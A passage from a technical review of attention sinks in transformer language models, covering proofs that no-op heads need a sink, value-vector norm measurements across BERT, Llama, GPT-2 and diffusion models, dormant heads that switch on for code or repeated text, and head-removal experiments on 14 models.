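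The same contrast appeared in models with two layers, two heads per layer and residual connections. All four heads had strong sinks at non-trigger positions in the softmax version, and none did in the ReLU version. The heads varied more in a softmax model with four layers of four heads. Every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention at any later position.

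These experiments partly answer the objection that the theorems use a worst-case loss, which is much stricter than the average loss used to train language models. Sinks formed even though training minimized an average loss and stopped at a modest error. However, the task was still the one in the proof, with an unambiguous trigger and an exact target.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The task would still require a sink if the default output were not zero. Suppose the head had to output some fixed vector $c$ at every non-trigger position, and the mean plus $c$ at the trigger. As with the constant update in the previous section, the head can do this by shifting every token's contribution by $c$. A value matrix can make that shift because every token has exactly one label set to 1. The new task is therefore equivalent to the old one, and BOS must still receive almost all the attention,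 but its contribution must now be close to $c$. The theorem thus shows that a head needs a fixed place to put its attention whenever it has to produce a constant default. The near-zero value vector comes from the choice of zero as the default, so the proof is not evidence that sinks in language models contribute nothing.

An exact default doesn't seem essential either. In Fesser and colleagues' toy task, sinks formed even when the head only had to shrink some vectors. Fesser and colleagues also varied the share of tokens for which the head had to output zero, from 10% to 90%. Sinks formed throughout this range, fastest when the share was about half.

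The restriction to one head is more serious, because two heads in the same layer can solve Ran-Milo's task without a sink. At every position, one head averages all the tokens except BOS and adds the result. The other computes the same average and subtracts it, except at the trigger, where it attends to BOS and outputs nothing. The two outputs therefore cancel everywhere except at the trigger, where the mean remains. This doesn't create a sink, because only the trigger's query attends strongly to BOS. The two-head models that Ran-Milo trained developed sinks anyway, which shows that training tends to find sinks even when the task doesn't require them.

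A feed-forward block would also remove the need for a sink. The head could write the mean of the earlier tokens into spare entries of the residual stream at every position, and the block could pass it on only at the trigger. If $m$ is one entry of the mean, between −1 and 1, and $b$ is the trigger label of the current token, the block can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m + 2b - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2b - 1)$$

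This equals $m$ when $b$ is 1 and zero when $b$ is 0. Real transformers have a feed-forward block and many heads in every layer, so the theorem doesn't establish that a language model needs sinks to behave this way. It applies to a head that has to keep its own output clean without help from the rest of the model. Whether real heads have to do this is an empirical question. Leaving the clean-up to later blocks would use space in the residual stream and some of those blocks' capacity, which is a reason to expect training to favour a sink, but the theorem doesn't measure how much of either it would use.

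The result for several layers says even less about real models. Its proof looks only at position 2, where a token can attend to BOS or to itself. BOS never receives anything from position 2, so the share of the token's own content that survives all $D$ layers is the product of the weights it gives itself in each layer. If no layer has a sink there, every one of these weights is at least $\varepsilon$, the product is at least $\varepsilon^D$, and

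$$\|Vz\| \leq \frac{2\eta}{\varepsilon^D}$$

with $V$ now the product of the value and output matrices of all the layers. The rest of the argument is the same as for one layer. But the conclusion is only that in some layer, one position gives nearly all its weight to BOS, the only other token it can see. An attention sink in the usual sense draws attention from many positions.

The required accuracy also becomes extreme as layers are added. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, limiting $\|Vz\|$ to 0.02 requires an error of at most 0.001 in one layer, $10^{-6}$ in four layers, and $10^{-34}$ in 32 layers. No trained model comes near an error of $10^{-34}$. A better proof might need much less accuracy and might also cover residual connections, which this one leaves out.

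### Which kinds of attention the proof covers

Softmax is not the only function to which the proof applies. Ran-Milo extends it to any form of attention that meets two conditions:

- The weights at each position add up to at least some constant $c > 0$.
- Adding another token to those in view never raises the weight of a token that was already there.

Because the total weight has a lower bound, a head can't withdraw its attention from every token. As the weight on ordinary tokens shrinks towards zero, the weight on BOS must be at least roughly $c$. The condition on added tokens lets the proof move from a long sequence to a short one. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero, meets both conditions because its weights still sum to one. A head that can ignore individual tokens completely therefore still needs a sink if it can't ignore all of them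 at once.

ReLU attention doesn't need a sink on this task because its total weight can be zero. Sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight between zero and one without comparing it with the others, can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention. Adding 1 to softmax's denominator, as Miller proposed, also lets the total approach zero. With an output gate, the attention weights can still meet both conditions, but the gate can shrink the output afterwards, so the head no longer has to erase the content of a token that receives weight.

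Some forms of attention fail only the condition on added tokens, such as softmax with scores multiplied by $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in view. This scaling keeps attention sharp in long texts. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.67. Adding a third token with a score of −10 raises that weight to 0.75, because the larger multiplier widens the gap between the first two. The proof doesn't cover this case, but the weights still sum to one, so there is no reason to expect the head to work without a sink.

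Ran-Milo argues from these results that penalizing attention to BOS, or spreading attention more evenly while keeping softmax, may damage a head's ability to do nothing or cause an equivalent sink to form at another position, head or layer. The more promising remedy would be to let heads output zero without placing weight on any token.

### A function that requires a sink, and the sinks in language models

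The one-layer theorem shows that a head with a certain behavior must have a sink, but not that every head with a sink behaves that way. For instance, a head that limits how much tokens mix would also attend to the first position. The result also depends on the task. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, another toy problem built around trigger tokens, a simplified loss has equally good solutions without a strong sink.

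The theorem can explain the sinks in language models only if two further conditions hold. Many heads would have to perform something like the trigger task, with a constant default over much of the text, and they would have to produce that default without help from the rest of the model. Individual examples such as the apostrophe head support the first condition, but can't establish it for the 99% of heads that have a sink in LLaMA3-8B.

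*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines how a sink arises inside a trained model, using the smallest GPT-2 and 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, the first position received an average of 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of each sample. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for the first position into a few very large entries. The key matrices of later heads turn those entries into a key that matches the query bias, which is a constant part of every query.

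Setting the query biases to zero reduced attention to the first position from 56% to 25%, and replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced it to under 2%. Erasing the first token's identity but keeping its position vector made almost no difference. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other architectures lack each of these components and still have sinks.

Different architectures thus form sinks in different ways, as one would expect if sinks serve a useful function and training can build them from whatever components a model has. That function could be a no-op, a limit on mixing, or both. The interventions in GPT-2 changed where attention went but didn't test whether the heads needed a no-op.

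The theorem also doesn't explain how training produces a sink, since it describes only models that already have a low loss. Su and colleagues list this as a gap in the no-op account generally, which doesn't yet explain how high attention scores and small value vectors reinforce each other during training, or why some sinks form away from the first position. Even in the toy models, the theorem doesn't explain why one head in the four-layer network developed no sink while others did. Ran-Milo suggests that predicting where sinks appear would require analyzing how training leads to one possible solution rather than another.

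## Whether the attended token contributes nothing: measurements of value vectors

Researchers can check whether sink tokens have short value vectors in any model whose weights are public, because running the model produces every value vector. They can't check this with an attention map, the grid of attention weights that most studies of attention plot. The map shows the weight on each value vector but not the vector's length, so high weights on the first token look the same whether its value vector is zero or long.

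### Three measures of a contribution

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Studies of value vectors use three norms. Here $W_O$ is the head's part of the output projection.

- $\|v_j\|$ is the norm of the value vector itself.
- $\|W_O v_j\|$ is its norm after the output projection, or the length of what token $j$ would add to the residual stream if it had a weight of one.
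- $A_{ij}\|W_O v_j\|$ is that norm multiplied by the attention weight, or the length of what token $j$ actually adds at position $i$.

Suppose value vectors have two entries, and the output projection doubles the first and halves the second. A head gives 90% of its attention to a sink and 5% to each of two other tokens.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Norm | Norm after projection | Weighted norm |
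|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A | 0.05 | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | (0, −3) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.075 |

The sink has 18 times the attention weight of token A but contributes less than a third as much. Tokens A and B have equal weights and equally long value vectors, but the projection makes A's contribution four times as large as B's.

The norm before the projection is the easiest to compute but the hardest to interpret, because it can change when the head's output does not. If we multiplied a head's value matrix by ten and divided its output projection by ten, every value vector in that head would be ten times as long, but the model would compute the same function. Comparing tokens within one head avoids this problem, but rescaling a single entry can still change their relative norms. In the example, we could halve the first entry of every value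 vector and make the projection quadruple that entry instead of doubling it. Token A's norm would fall to 1.5 while B's stayed at 3, and the head's output would not change. Neither rescaling affects the norm after the projection.

### BERT's separator token

The method comes from work on BERT. Clark and colleagues did not measure value vectors. Their finding that small changes in the separator's attention weight barely affect the model's loss came from a gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$. Then

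$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{is}} = g_i \cdot v_s$$

This product is small if the value vector is short, if $g_i$ is short, or if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. A short $g_i$ would mean that the model is insensitive to anything the head writes at position $i$. Comparing tokens helps separate these cases because $g_i$ is the same for every token the head attends to from position $i$.

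Clark and colleagues were right to take gradients with respect to attention weights instead of attention scores. The gradient with respect to the separator's score is $A_{is}\, g_i \cdot (v_s - o_i)$. As the separator's weight approaches one, the output $o_i$ approaches $v_s$ and this gradient vanishes, however long $v_s$ is. But even the gradient with respect to the weight measures only the effect of a slight change, not the effect of removing the separator's whole contribution.

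Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that nobody had shown that heavy attention to the separator collects little information. They proposed measuring this with the weighted norm, and ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. Punctuation, the separator and the marker that opens every BERT input again had high attention weights, but their contributions, measured by weighted norm, were generally small.

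To see how a large weight could produce a small contribution, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the norm of its vector after the projection. They pooled about 2.2 billion pairs of positions from all 144 heads.

| Token | Correlation between weight and norm |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
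| All other tokens | −0.06 |

A token's projected value vector is the same whichever position attends to it, so differences between queries within one head and passage can't explain the correlation for the separator. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the heads separately, most of them fit the same pattern, in which heads that gave the separator a lot of weight tended to have short value vectors for it. This supports the no-op hypothesis more strongly than a low average would, because the hypothesis requires a short value vector only in heads that attend heavily to the sink.

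Tokens that are not sinks can also have short value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary by how often each word occurs in the training data, and found that rarer words had longer projected value vectors, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was still 0.69 when they left out punctuation and the special markers. The separator is the 28th most common of about 30,000 entries, and the full stop and comma rank second and third. Part of the separator's small norm may therefore reflect how BERT treats any very common token. Comparing the separator with another very common word, such as "the", would be a fairer test than comparing it with the average word.

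### Value-state drains in language models

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) use the term "value-state drain" for the observation that a sink token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. They illustrate it with Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of two short sentences about the weather. Over all layers and heads, the BOS token's projected value vectors were much shorter on average than those of the other tokens. Their plot of the distribution omits 2% of the values as outliers to make it easier to read.

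Each head's value vector for BOS is the same in every text, so a single prompt is enough to measure it, though the tokens it is compared with change from prompt to prompt.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has short value vectors, which fits this pattern. They measured the norm before the projection and compared it with the mean for the other tokens. The short value vectors may seem odd, because from about the second block onwards the first token's residual stream vector is far longer than any other token's.

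A token can have a long vector in the residual stream and still contribute little through attention, because the vector is rescaled before each attention block. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest 1. Rescaling it to a root-mean-square of 1 turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06, whereas the entries of an ordinary vector of all 1s would stay at 1. The head's value matrix therefore receives almost nothing from the first token except its few enormous entries, and if the matrix responds weakly to those, the value vector will be short.

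Diffusion language models show a smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary ones from each of two such models, LLaDA and Dream, while the models solved mathematics and programming problems. In LLaDA, the value vectors of sinks had a mean norm of 2.36 before the projection, which is 31% of the 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the mean was 3.15 for sinks, or 40% of the 7.79 for ordinary tokens.

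If those percentages hold in the heads that use the sink, they are too high for a convincing no-op. A head that put all its attention on a token with a value vector 31% of the usual length would write about as much as one that averaged ten ordinary vectors pointing in unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues also measured a dedicated sink token they had added to their own models. In the middle layers, it had a much smaller norm than other tokens and drew a large share of attention, but this pattern did not hold in the first few or last layers.

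Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured Llama models with a score that also takes direction into account. Let $u_i$ be the total update that all the heads in a layer write at position $i$. The contribution of token $j$ through one head is

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|W_O v_j\|}{\|u_i\|}\,\cos(u_i, W_O v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 if the token's projected value vector points in the same direction as the total update, 0 if it is perpendicular, and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. Contributions can thus be negative, and they add up to one over all heads and tokens.

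On web text, the first token received 70.8% of the attention in the 8-billion-parameter model and supplied 14.2% of the update. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it received 63.2% and supplied 24.3%. (Cunningham and Muça Cirone print the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one, which may be a copying error.) The first token's share of the attention in the 8-billion-parameter model was about five times its share of the update, but its contribution was still well above zero.

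### What the sink is compared with

These studies agree that sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, but they measured different things and averaged them in different ways.

| Source | Model | Measure | Comparison | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | BERT-base | Norm after projection, with and without the weight | Other types of token | By layer and by head |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Norm after projection | Other tokens in the prompt | All layers and heads together |
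| Gu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | Norm before projection | Mean of the other tokens | By layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaDA, Dream | Norm before projection | A sample of ordinary tokens | Mean over heads |
| Cunningham and Muça Cirone | Llama models | Weight, norm and direction | The layer's total update | All layers, heads and positions |

An average over heads can hide large differences between them. Suppose a sink's value vector were a tenth of the ordinary length in 77% of heads and fully ordinary in the other 23%. The average would be 31%, the same as in LLaDA. A sink with a moderately short value vector in every head could give the same average. The no-op hypothesis would fit most heads in the first case but few, if any, in the second. A simple average also includes heads that hardly attend to the sink, to which the hypothesis doesn't apply. A better test would report the norm separately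 for heads that give the sink nearly all their attention weight, since some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length.

The averages also can't show how the contributions of different heads combine. Suppose each of 32 heads in a layer wrote a vector of length 0.1. Their sum would have a length of about 0.57 if the vectors pointed in unrelated directions and 3.2 if they all pointed the same way. Whether either total is large depends on the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. An update of length 3 would be considerable if that vector had length 10 but barely noticeable if it had length 1,000. The table includes no comparisons with the residual stream itself.

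### Why a small vector can still matter

A short vector can also carry a clear signal if it is always the same. Suppose a dormant head writes a vector of length 0.1 in a fixed direction of a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. An ordinary update of length 1 in a random direction has a component of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, along that fixed direction. The sink's vector is about six times as strong there as the interference from an update ten times its length. A later layer could learn to read that direction to detect whether the head is dormant. When the sink is a BOS token, its value vector never changes, so the direction is reliable.

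Norms also don't show whether contributions cancel or reinforce each other. In the example with tokens A and B, token B contributes −0.075 to the second entry of the output and the sink contributes 0.09, so the entry is 0.015 instead of −0.075. If B's value vector pointed the other way, the entry would be 0.165, but the norms in the table would be the same.

Direction matters a great deal for real sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which of the three factors in their score best accounts for its variation in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weight and norm together accounted for 58% of the variance for tokens other than the first, but only 16% for the first token, where the cosine alone accounted for 52%. A weighted norm like that of Kobayashi and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how much a sink contributes at a particular position, even if it correctly shows that the contribution is usually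 small.

In the same model, the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of the other tokens. The average cosine was about −0.2 between the first token and the others, and about 0.2 among the others. A head's output can therefore be smallest when the sink has less than all the attention. Let $\bar v$ be the average of the other tokens' projected value vectors under their rescaled weights, and let $\tilde v_s$ be the sink's projected value vector. If the sink has weight $a$, the length of the head's output is given by

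$$\|W_O o_i\|^2 = a^2\|\tilde v_s\|^2 + 2a(1-a)\,\tilde v_s \cdot \bar v + (1-a)^2\|\bar v\|^2$$

When the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions, the middle term is negative. Suppose the other tokens' projected value vectors all have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.3, with the cosines that Cunningham and Muça Cirone report. The even average of many other tokens' vectors then has a length of about 0.45. The output has a length of 0.30 if the sink receives all the attention, but only 0.19 if it receives 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone plot output length against the sink's attention weight for a real head, and that curve also reaches its minimum at a weight well below one.

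They conclude that sinks actively suppress information instead of passively absorbing attention. Ordinary tokens' value vectors share a direction, so many small attention weights on them add up. The sink's value vector opposes that direction and cancels some of the sum. This conflicts with the claim that the sink token contributes nothing, but not with the claim that the head does nothing, because the sink's nonzero value vector brings the head closer to a no-op.

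A toy model by Guo and colleagues leads to a similar result by a different route. In their Bigram-Backcopy task, a model predicts characters from the one before, except after three trigger characters, when it has to copy the character that preceded the trigger. The feed-forward block handles ordinary predictions, so the attention head has nothing to add to them. Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which the head writes directly to the scores for the next character. Let $\alpha$ be the attention score of the BOS token, with all other scores at zero, and let $\beta_k$ be what BOS adds to the score for character $k$. Each earlier occurrence of that character adds $\xi_k$. If it has occurred $M_k$ times among $M$ tokens, the head adds

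$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

The prediction is unaffected if this number is the same for every character, because the final softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. That happens when

$$\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k\,\xi_k$$

for some constant $c$. The best value vector for the sink is therefore not zero, even if $c$ is. It has a small negative entry wherever the other tokens leave a small positive contribution. If $\alpha$ is 6, $c$ is zero and $M_k\xi_k$ is 20, for example, $\beta_k$ is about −0.05. The cancellation is exact only because Guo and colleagues assume that the counts $M_k$ never change. A BOS token's value vector can't adapt to the text, so in a language model it could cancel only what the leftover contributions have in common from one text to the next.

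### What norms can establish

With the weights and projected norms for one head at one position, it is possible to put a limit on the head's output:

$$\|W_O o_i\| \leq \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

If the sink gets 99% of the weight and its value vector has a norm of 0.03, and no other token's value vector has a norm above 1, the output's norm is at most 0.04. The head then writes very little at that position, whatever the directions of the vectors. Researchers can also measure the output's norm directly, which accounts for cancellation between value vectors. A small output norm can indicate that the head is inactive. If a head instead gives 99% of its weight to a token with an ordinary-sized value vector, it writes an ordinary-sized update, which counts against the hypothesis.

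Measuring a value vector's norm can show that the vector is small, but not why. Guo and colleagues tracked the BOS token's value vector during training on the Bigram-Backcopy task. Prediction errors were close to zero after about 1,000 steps, but the token's attention score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long afterwards. They argue that each change drives the other. When the value vector is small, unused attention can go to BOS without doing harm, so training raises the token's score. The higher score makes any unhelpful content in the value vector more damaging, so training removes that content. They also saw the BOS token's value vectors shrink during the training of OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model.

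This account may explain how a sink's value vector becomes small, but it doesn't settle why heads began to attend to the sink. If heads began attending to the first token to limit mixing between other tokens, the same process could have shrunk its value vectors afterwards. So the measurements are compatible with both explanations.

To find out whether a model depends on what remains of the sink token's value vector, researchers have to change the vector, and the result may depend on whether they do so during or after training. Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model with the added sink token's value vectors fixed at zero, and it scored about the same on five benchmarks as it did with learned values. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors in an already trained Llama model, and its perplexity rose steadily as the vectors approached zero. A model may therefore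 be able to learn its task without a non-zero value vector at the sink, but still come to rely on one if it is present during training.

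## Dormant heads that switch on for particular inputs

A short value vector at the sink shows that a head writes little while it attends there, but not that the head ever does anything else. Some heads may attend to the BOS token in every text because they never learned a useful function during training. The sink would not be an off state for these heads, since they would never switch on.

Weight decay gives an indirect reason to doubt that most heads with sinks are useless. Training usually includes it, and it steadily pulls every weight towards zero. In a head without a function, nothing would counteract that pull, so the value vectors of ordinary tokens should shrink along with the sink's. The head could then attend anywhere without effect and would not need a sink. In explaining why sinks form, Guo and colleagues make the related assumption that ordinary tokens keep long value vectors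 because the head needs them on other inputs. To test this directly, researchers have to remove the same head on different inputs and measure how much worse the model performs on each.

### A copying head in a toy model

The cleanest example is a one-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained on their Bigram-Backcopy task, which requires copying after any of three trigger characters and ordinary prediction after all others. The model has a single softmax head and a feed-forward block, and it reads sequences built from 64 characters. The next-character probabilities after ordinary characters come from a small collection of Shakespeare, and the triggers are the three most frequent characters, *t*, *e* and the space.

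The trained head attends mostly to BOS at ordinary characters and to the preceding character at triggers. In the simplified version of the model, BOS has a score of $\alpha$ at an ordinary character and every other token has a score of 0. At a trigger, the preceding character has a score of $\lambda$ and every other token, including BOS, has a score of 0. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 10 and there are 100 characters after BOS, the head gives 99.5% of its attention to BOS at an ordinary character and 99.5% to the preceding character at a trigger. The head turns on because the sink's score falls and the preceding character's score rises.

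Guo and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn and measured the model's predictions separately for the two parts of the task.

| Component set to zero | Predictions after ordinary characters | Predictions after triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | As good as before | Worse than random guessing |
| Feed-forward block | Close to random guessing | Still clearly better than random guessing |

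The model depended heavily on the head after triggers but not after ordinary characters, where removing it did no harm. If random guessing means giving all 64 characters equal probability, its loss is $\ln 64$, or about 4.16. A higher loss means the model typically gave the correct character a probability below 1/64. The feed-forward block therefore seems to make confident wrong predictions after triggers, which the head normally overrides.

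The two states are not perfectly distinct. On some inputs, ordinary characters attend to a trigger instead of BOS. This may still be a no-op, because triggers have value vectors of zero in the simplified model. When Guo and colleagues trained the model without a BOS token, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to serve as sinks instead.

The timing during training also fits the hypothesis. Attention to BOS began to rise as the loss after triggers fell, while the head was learning the function it would need to switch off elsewhere.

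Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model with ReLU attention instead of softmax. It reached the best possible loss on both parts of the task after about 200 training steps. Its attention to BOS stayed at zero throughout, and the BOS token's value vector did not shrink. As in Ran-Milo's ReLU models, the head could switch off without a sink.

This toy model was likely to develop a head with two states because its task has two parts and only one requires attention. A language model has many heads, and its task doesn't divide as clearly into parts that require attention and parts that don't.

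### A head for code in Llama 2

Guo and colleagues found that one of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and dormant on prose. It is head 25 in layer 16, counting both from zero. (One sentence of their paper gives head 26, apparently by mistake, since the figure and the rest of the text have 25.) They plotted the head's attention on three random samples from Wikipedia and three from GitHub. It showed a clear sink on the Wikipedia samples and none on the GitHub ones.

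Guo and colleagues then set the head's value vectors to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose considerably on GitHub text but hardly changed on Wikipedia text. They show both changes in a plot but don't give the numbers in the text.

The Wikipedia result suggests that later layers don't rely on a constant update from this head while it is dormant. Measuring the sink's value vector could not have shown this.

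The GitHub result might instead arise because predictions on code are more fragile, so that removing almost any head would do more harm there. Code might also make heads in general move their attention away from the sink. Guo and colleagues present two more heads from the same layer. Head 28 is evidence against this general effect on attention, because it is more dormant on GitHub and more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is also dormant on some inputs and active on others, but shows no visible difference between the two sources.

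Head 25 may respond to particular features that distinguish code from prose, such as indentation, brackets or the frequent repetition of exact names, rather than to code in general. The experiment compares whole sequences, so it doesn't show whether the head is on throughout a piece of code or only at certain tokens. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition that turns it on was easy to interpret, and they suggest that other heads may have subtler conditions.

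### An apostrophe and a repeated sequence

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which attends to BOS unless the previous token is an apostrophe, has a much more precise condition for switching on. It is in the first layer, where each token's vector holds only information about that token, so the attention score can depend only on the two tokens and the distance between them. Barbero and colleagues show the head's attention on a short greeting that contains "I've" and "you're". They compare its behaviour to an if-else statement and describe the default as an approximate no-op.

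Barbero and colleagues also call the head a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task, but it only partly resembles the task. In the toy task, the trigger token attends to the character before it, and the head copies that character, whatever it is. In Gemma, the trigger is the token being attended to, so the head always delivers an apostrophe's value vector. This signals that an apostrophe came just before, and the head never has to copy arbitrary content. The evidence is also weaker than for the Llama head. Barbero and colleagues infer from the lengths of the head's value vectors that it writes little by default, and they report no test in which they remove it.

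Induction heads are a better match for the toy task. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated passage. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, studied these heads in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. On ordinary text, they attend mostly to BOS. Three of them in GPT-2 gave it between 79% and 97% of their attention.

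To turn the heads on, Li used a BOS token followed by the same random sequence twice. During the first copy, the induction heads had no repeated pattern to continue and kept attending to BOS. During the second copy, 84 to 93% of their attention went to the positions an induction head should find. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Wikipedia and GitHub because both copies contain the same tokens in the same order, so the kind of text can't explain the change.

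Li also measured how strongly each head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, can amplify differences between tokens before those differences die out. Li computes this measure, called a Kreiss constant, after subtracting the part that the causal mask forces on every head. A head that puts all its attention on BOS scores about 1, which means no amplification. For GPT-2's induction heads, the constant rose from between 1.0 and 1.6 on ordinary text to between 2.0 and 2.8 on the repeated sequences. The gain, measured against shuffled attention patterns, correlated with how much a head behaved like an induction head, at 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia-410m, but only 0.18 in Llama-3-8B. Heads that always attend to the previous token showed no such gain, since they were already active.

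All these measurements come from attention weights, so they show that induction heads shift attention away from the sink when there is something to copy, but not how much the heads add to the residual stream while attending to the sink.

In Llama-3-8B, Li also disabled the sink by fixing the three enormous entries in the residual stream that create it. Average attention to BOS fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, and the attention that had gone to BOS spread across many tokens instead of concentrating on another one. This would be expected if most of that attention had no useful target. However, the intervention also raised the model's loss steeply, so the heads were no longer processing normal inputs.

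### Dormant heads and inactive heads

The examples so far have relied on two kinds of evidence, which may disagree. One is the head's attention and output, and the other is the effect of removing the head. A head is dormant on a given input if it attends mostly to a sink and adds little to the residual stream. It is inactive on that input if setting its output to zero has little effect on the model's performance.

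The Llama 2 head is both dormant and inactive on Wikipedia, and neither on GitHub. The other combinations are possible too.

| | Removing the head does little harm | Removing the head does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly attends to a sink | The Llama 2 head on Wikipedia | A head that is on at a few important positions, or one whose sink writes something later layers use |
| Mostly attends to other tokens | A head whose value vectors are all short, or one whose work other heads duplicate | The Llama 2 head on GitHub |

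Averages are especially likely to mislead when a head rarely switches on. Suppose that, on a prompt of 3,000 tokens, a head puts 98% of its attention on the sink at all but 30 positions, and none on the sink at those 30. Its average attention to the sink is 97%, so it looks almost permanently dormant. Yet one of those 30 positions may be the last, from which the model predicts its answer. Averaging the length of the head's output can mislead in the same way. If the output has length 1 at the 30 positions and 0.03 elsewhere, the average is only 0.04.

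### Removing heads from 14 models

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads a model can do without on a given input, and how well attention to the first token identifies those heads. Earlier work on translation models removed heads permanently, which finds heads that are never much use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead chose which heads to remove on each forward pass, so a head could be removed for one question and kept for the next.

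Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The main benchmark was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each prompt included five worked examples and was usually about 3,000 tokens long. As the model processed a prompt, they used a score function to rate every head and set the outputs of heads beyond a threshold to zero at every position. They varied the threshold to zero out up to about 30% of the heads.

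There were six basic scores.

| Score | Marks a head as possibly inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | It is high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | It is low, so attention falls on few tokens |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | It is small |
| Average norm of all value vectors | It is small |
| Norm of the head's output at the last position | It is small |
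| Average norm of the head's output over all positions | It is small |

Each score also had a version divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 in total. For the average output norm, the relative score of head $h$ in a layer with $H$ heads is

$$r_h = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|o_i^{(h)}\|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|o_i^{(h')}\|}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A score of 0.1 means that the head's output is on average a tenth as long as is typical for its layer. This adjustment matters because vectors have very different lengths in different layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 could be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

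For each model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. They could remove an average of 4.6% of heads when they selected them by first-token attention, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other 11 scores for each model.

| Family | Models | First-token attention | Best other score for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
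| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because it compares a single score with whichever of 11 others did best on each model. The maximum of 11 noisy results tends to be too high, particularly when researchers pick it using the same questions. But this can't explain the whole gap. The output norm relative to the layer was the best score on 8 of the 14 models, and on a ninth, Qwen2.5-3B, it allowed the removal of 7.3% of heads. Even if it had found no removable heads in the other five, its average over all 14 models would be 8.8%, nearly twice the figure for first-token attention.

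Including the output projection in the norm also made little difference. Across three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove an average of 8.6% of heads when they measured the norm before the projection and 8.3% when they measured it after.

The ranking held on two other benchmarks. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the averages were 10.0% for first-token attention and 21.4% for the best alternative. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, they were 6.9% and 14.5%.

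Results for individual models are much less reliable. On MMLU, first-token attention identified 8.6% of heads as removable in Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.0% in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. On PIQA the order reversed, with 0% in the original and 31.3% in the fine-tuned version. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes how heads score, so these swings probably come from the sharp 1% cutoff, which a slowly falling curve can cross early or late. The 14 models are also not independent, since the four OLMo-2 models, for example, are one base model and three fine-tuned versions of it.

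### Why first-token attention fails in OLMo-2

More than half of the average gap between the two columns comes from the OLMo-2 models. They tend to use an additional sink later in the text, so a dormant head can split its attention between that sink and the first token. A score that counts only attention to the first token misses such heads.

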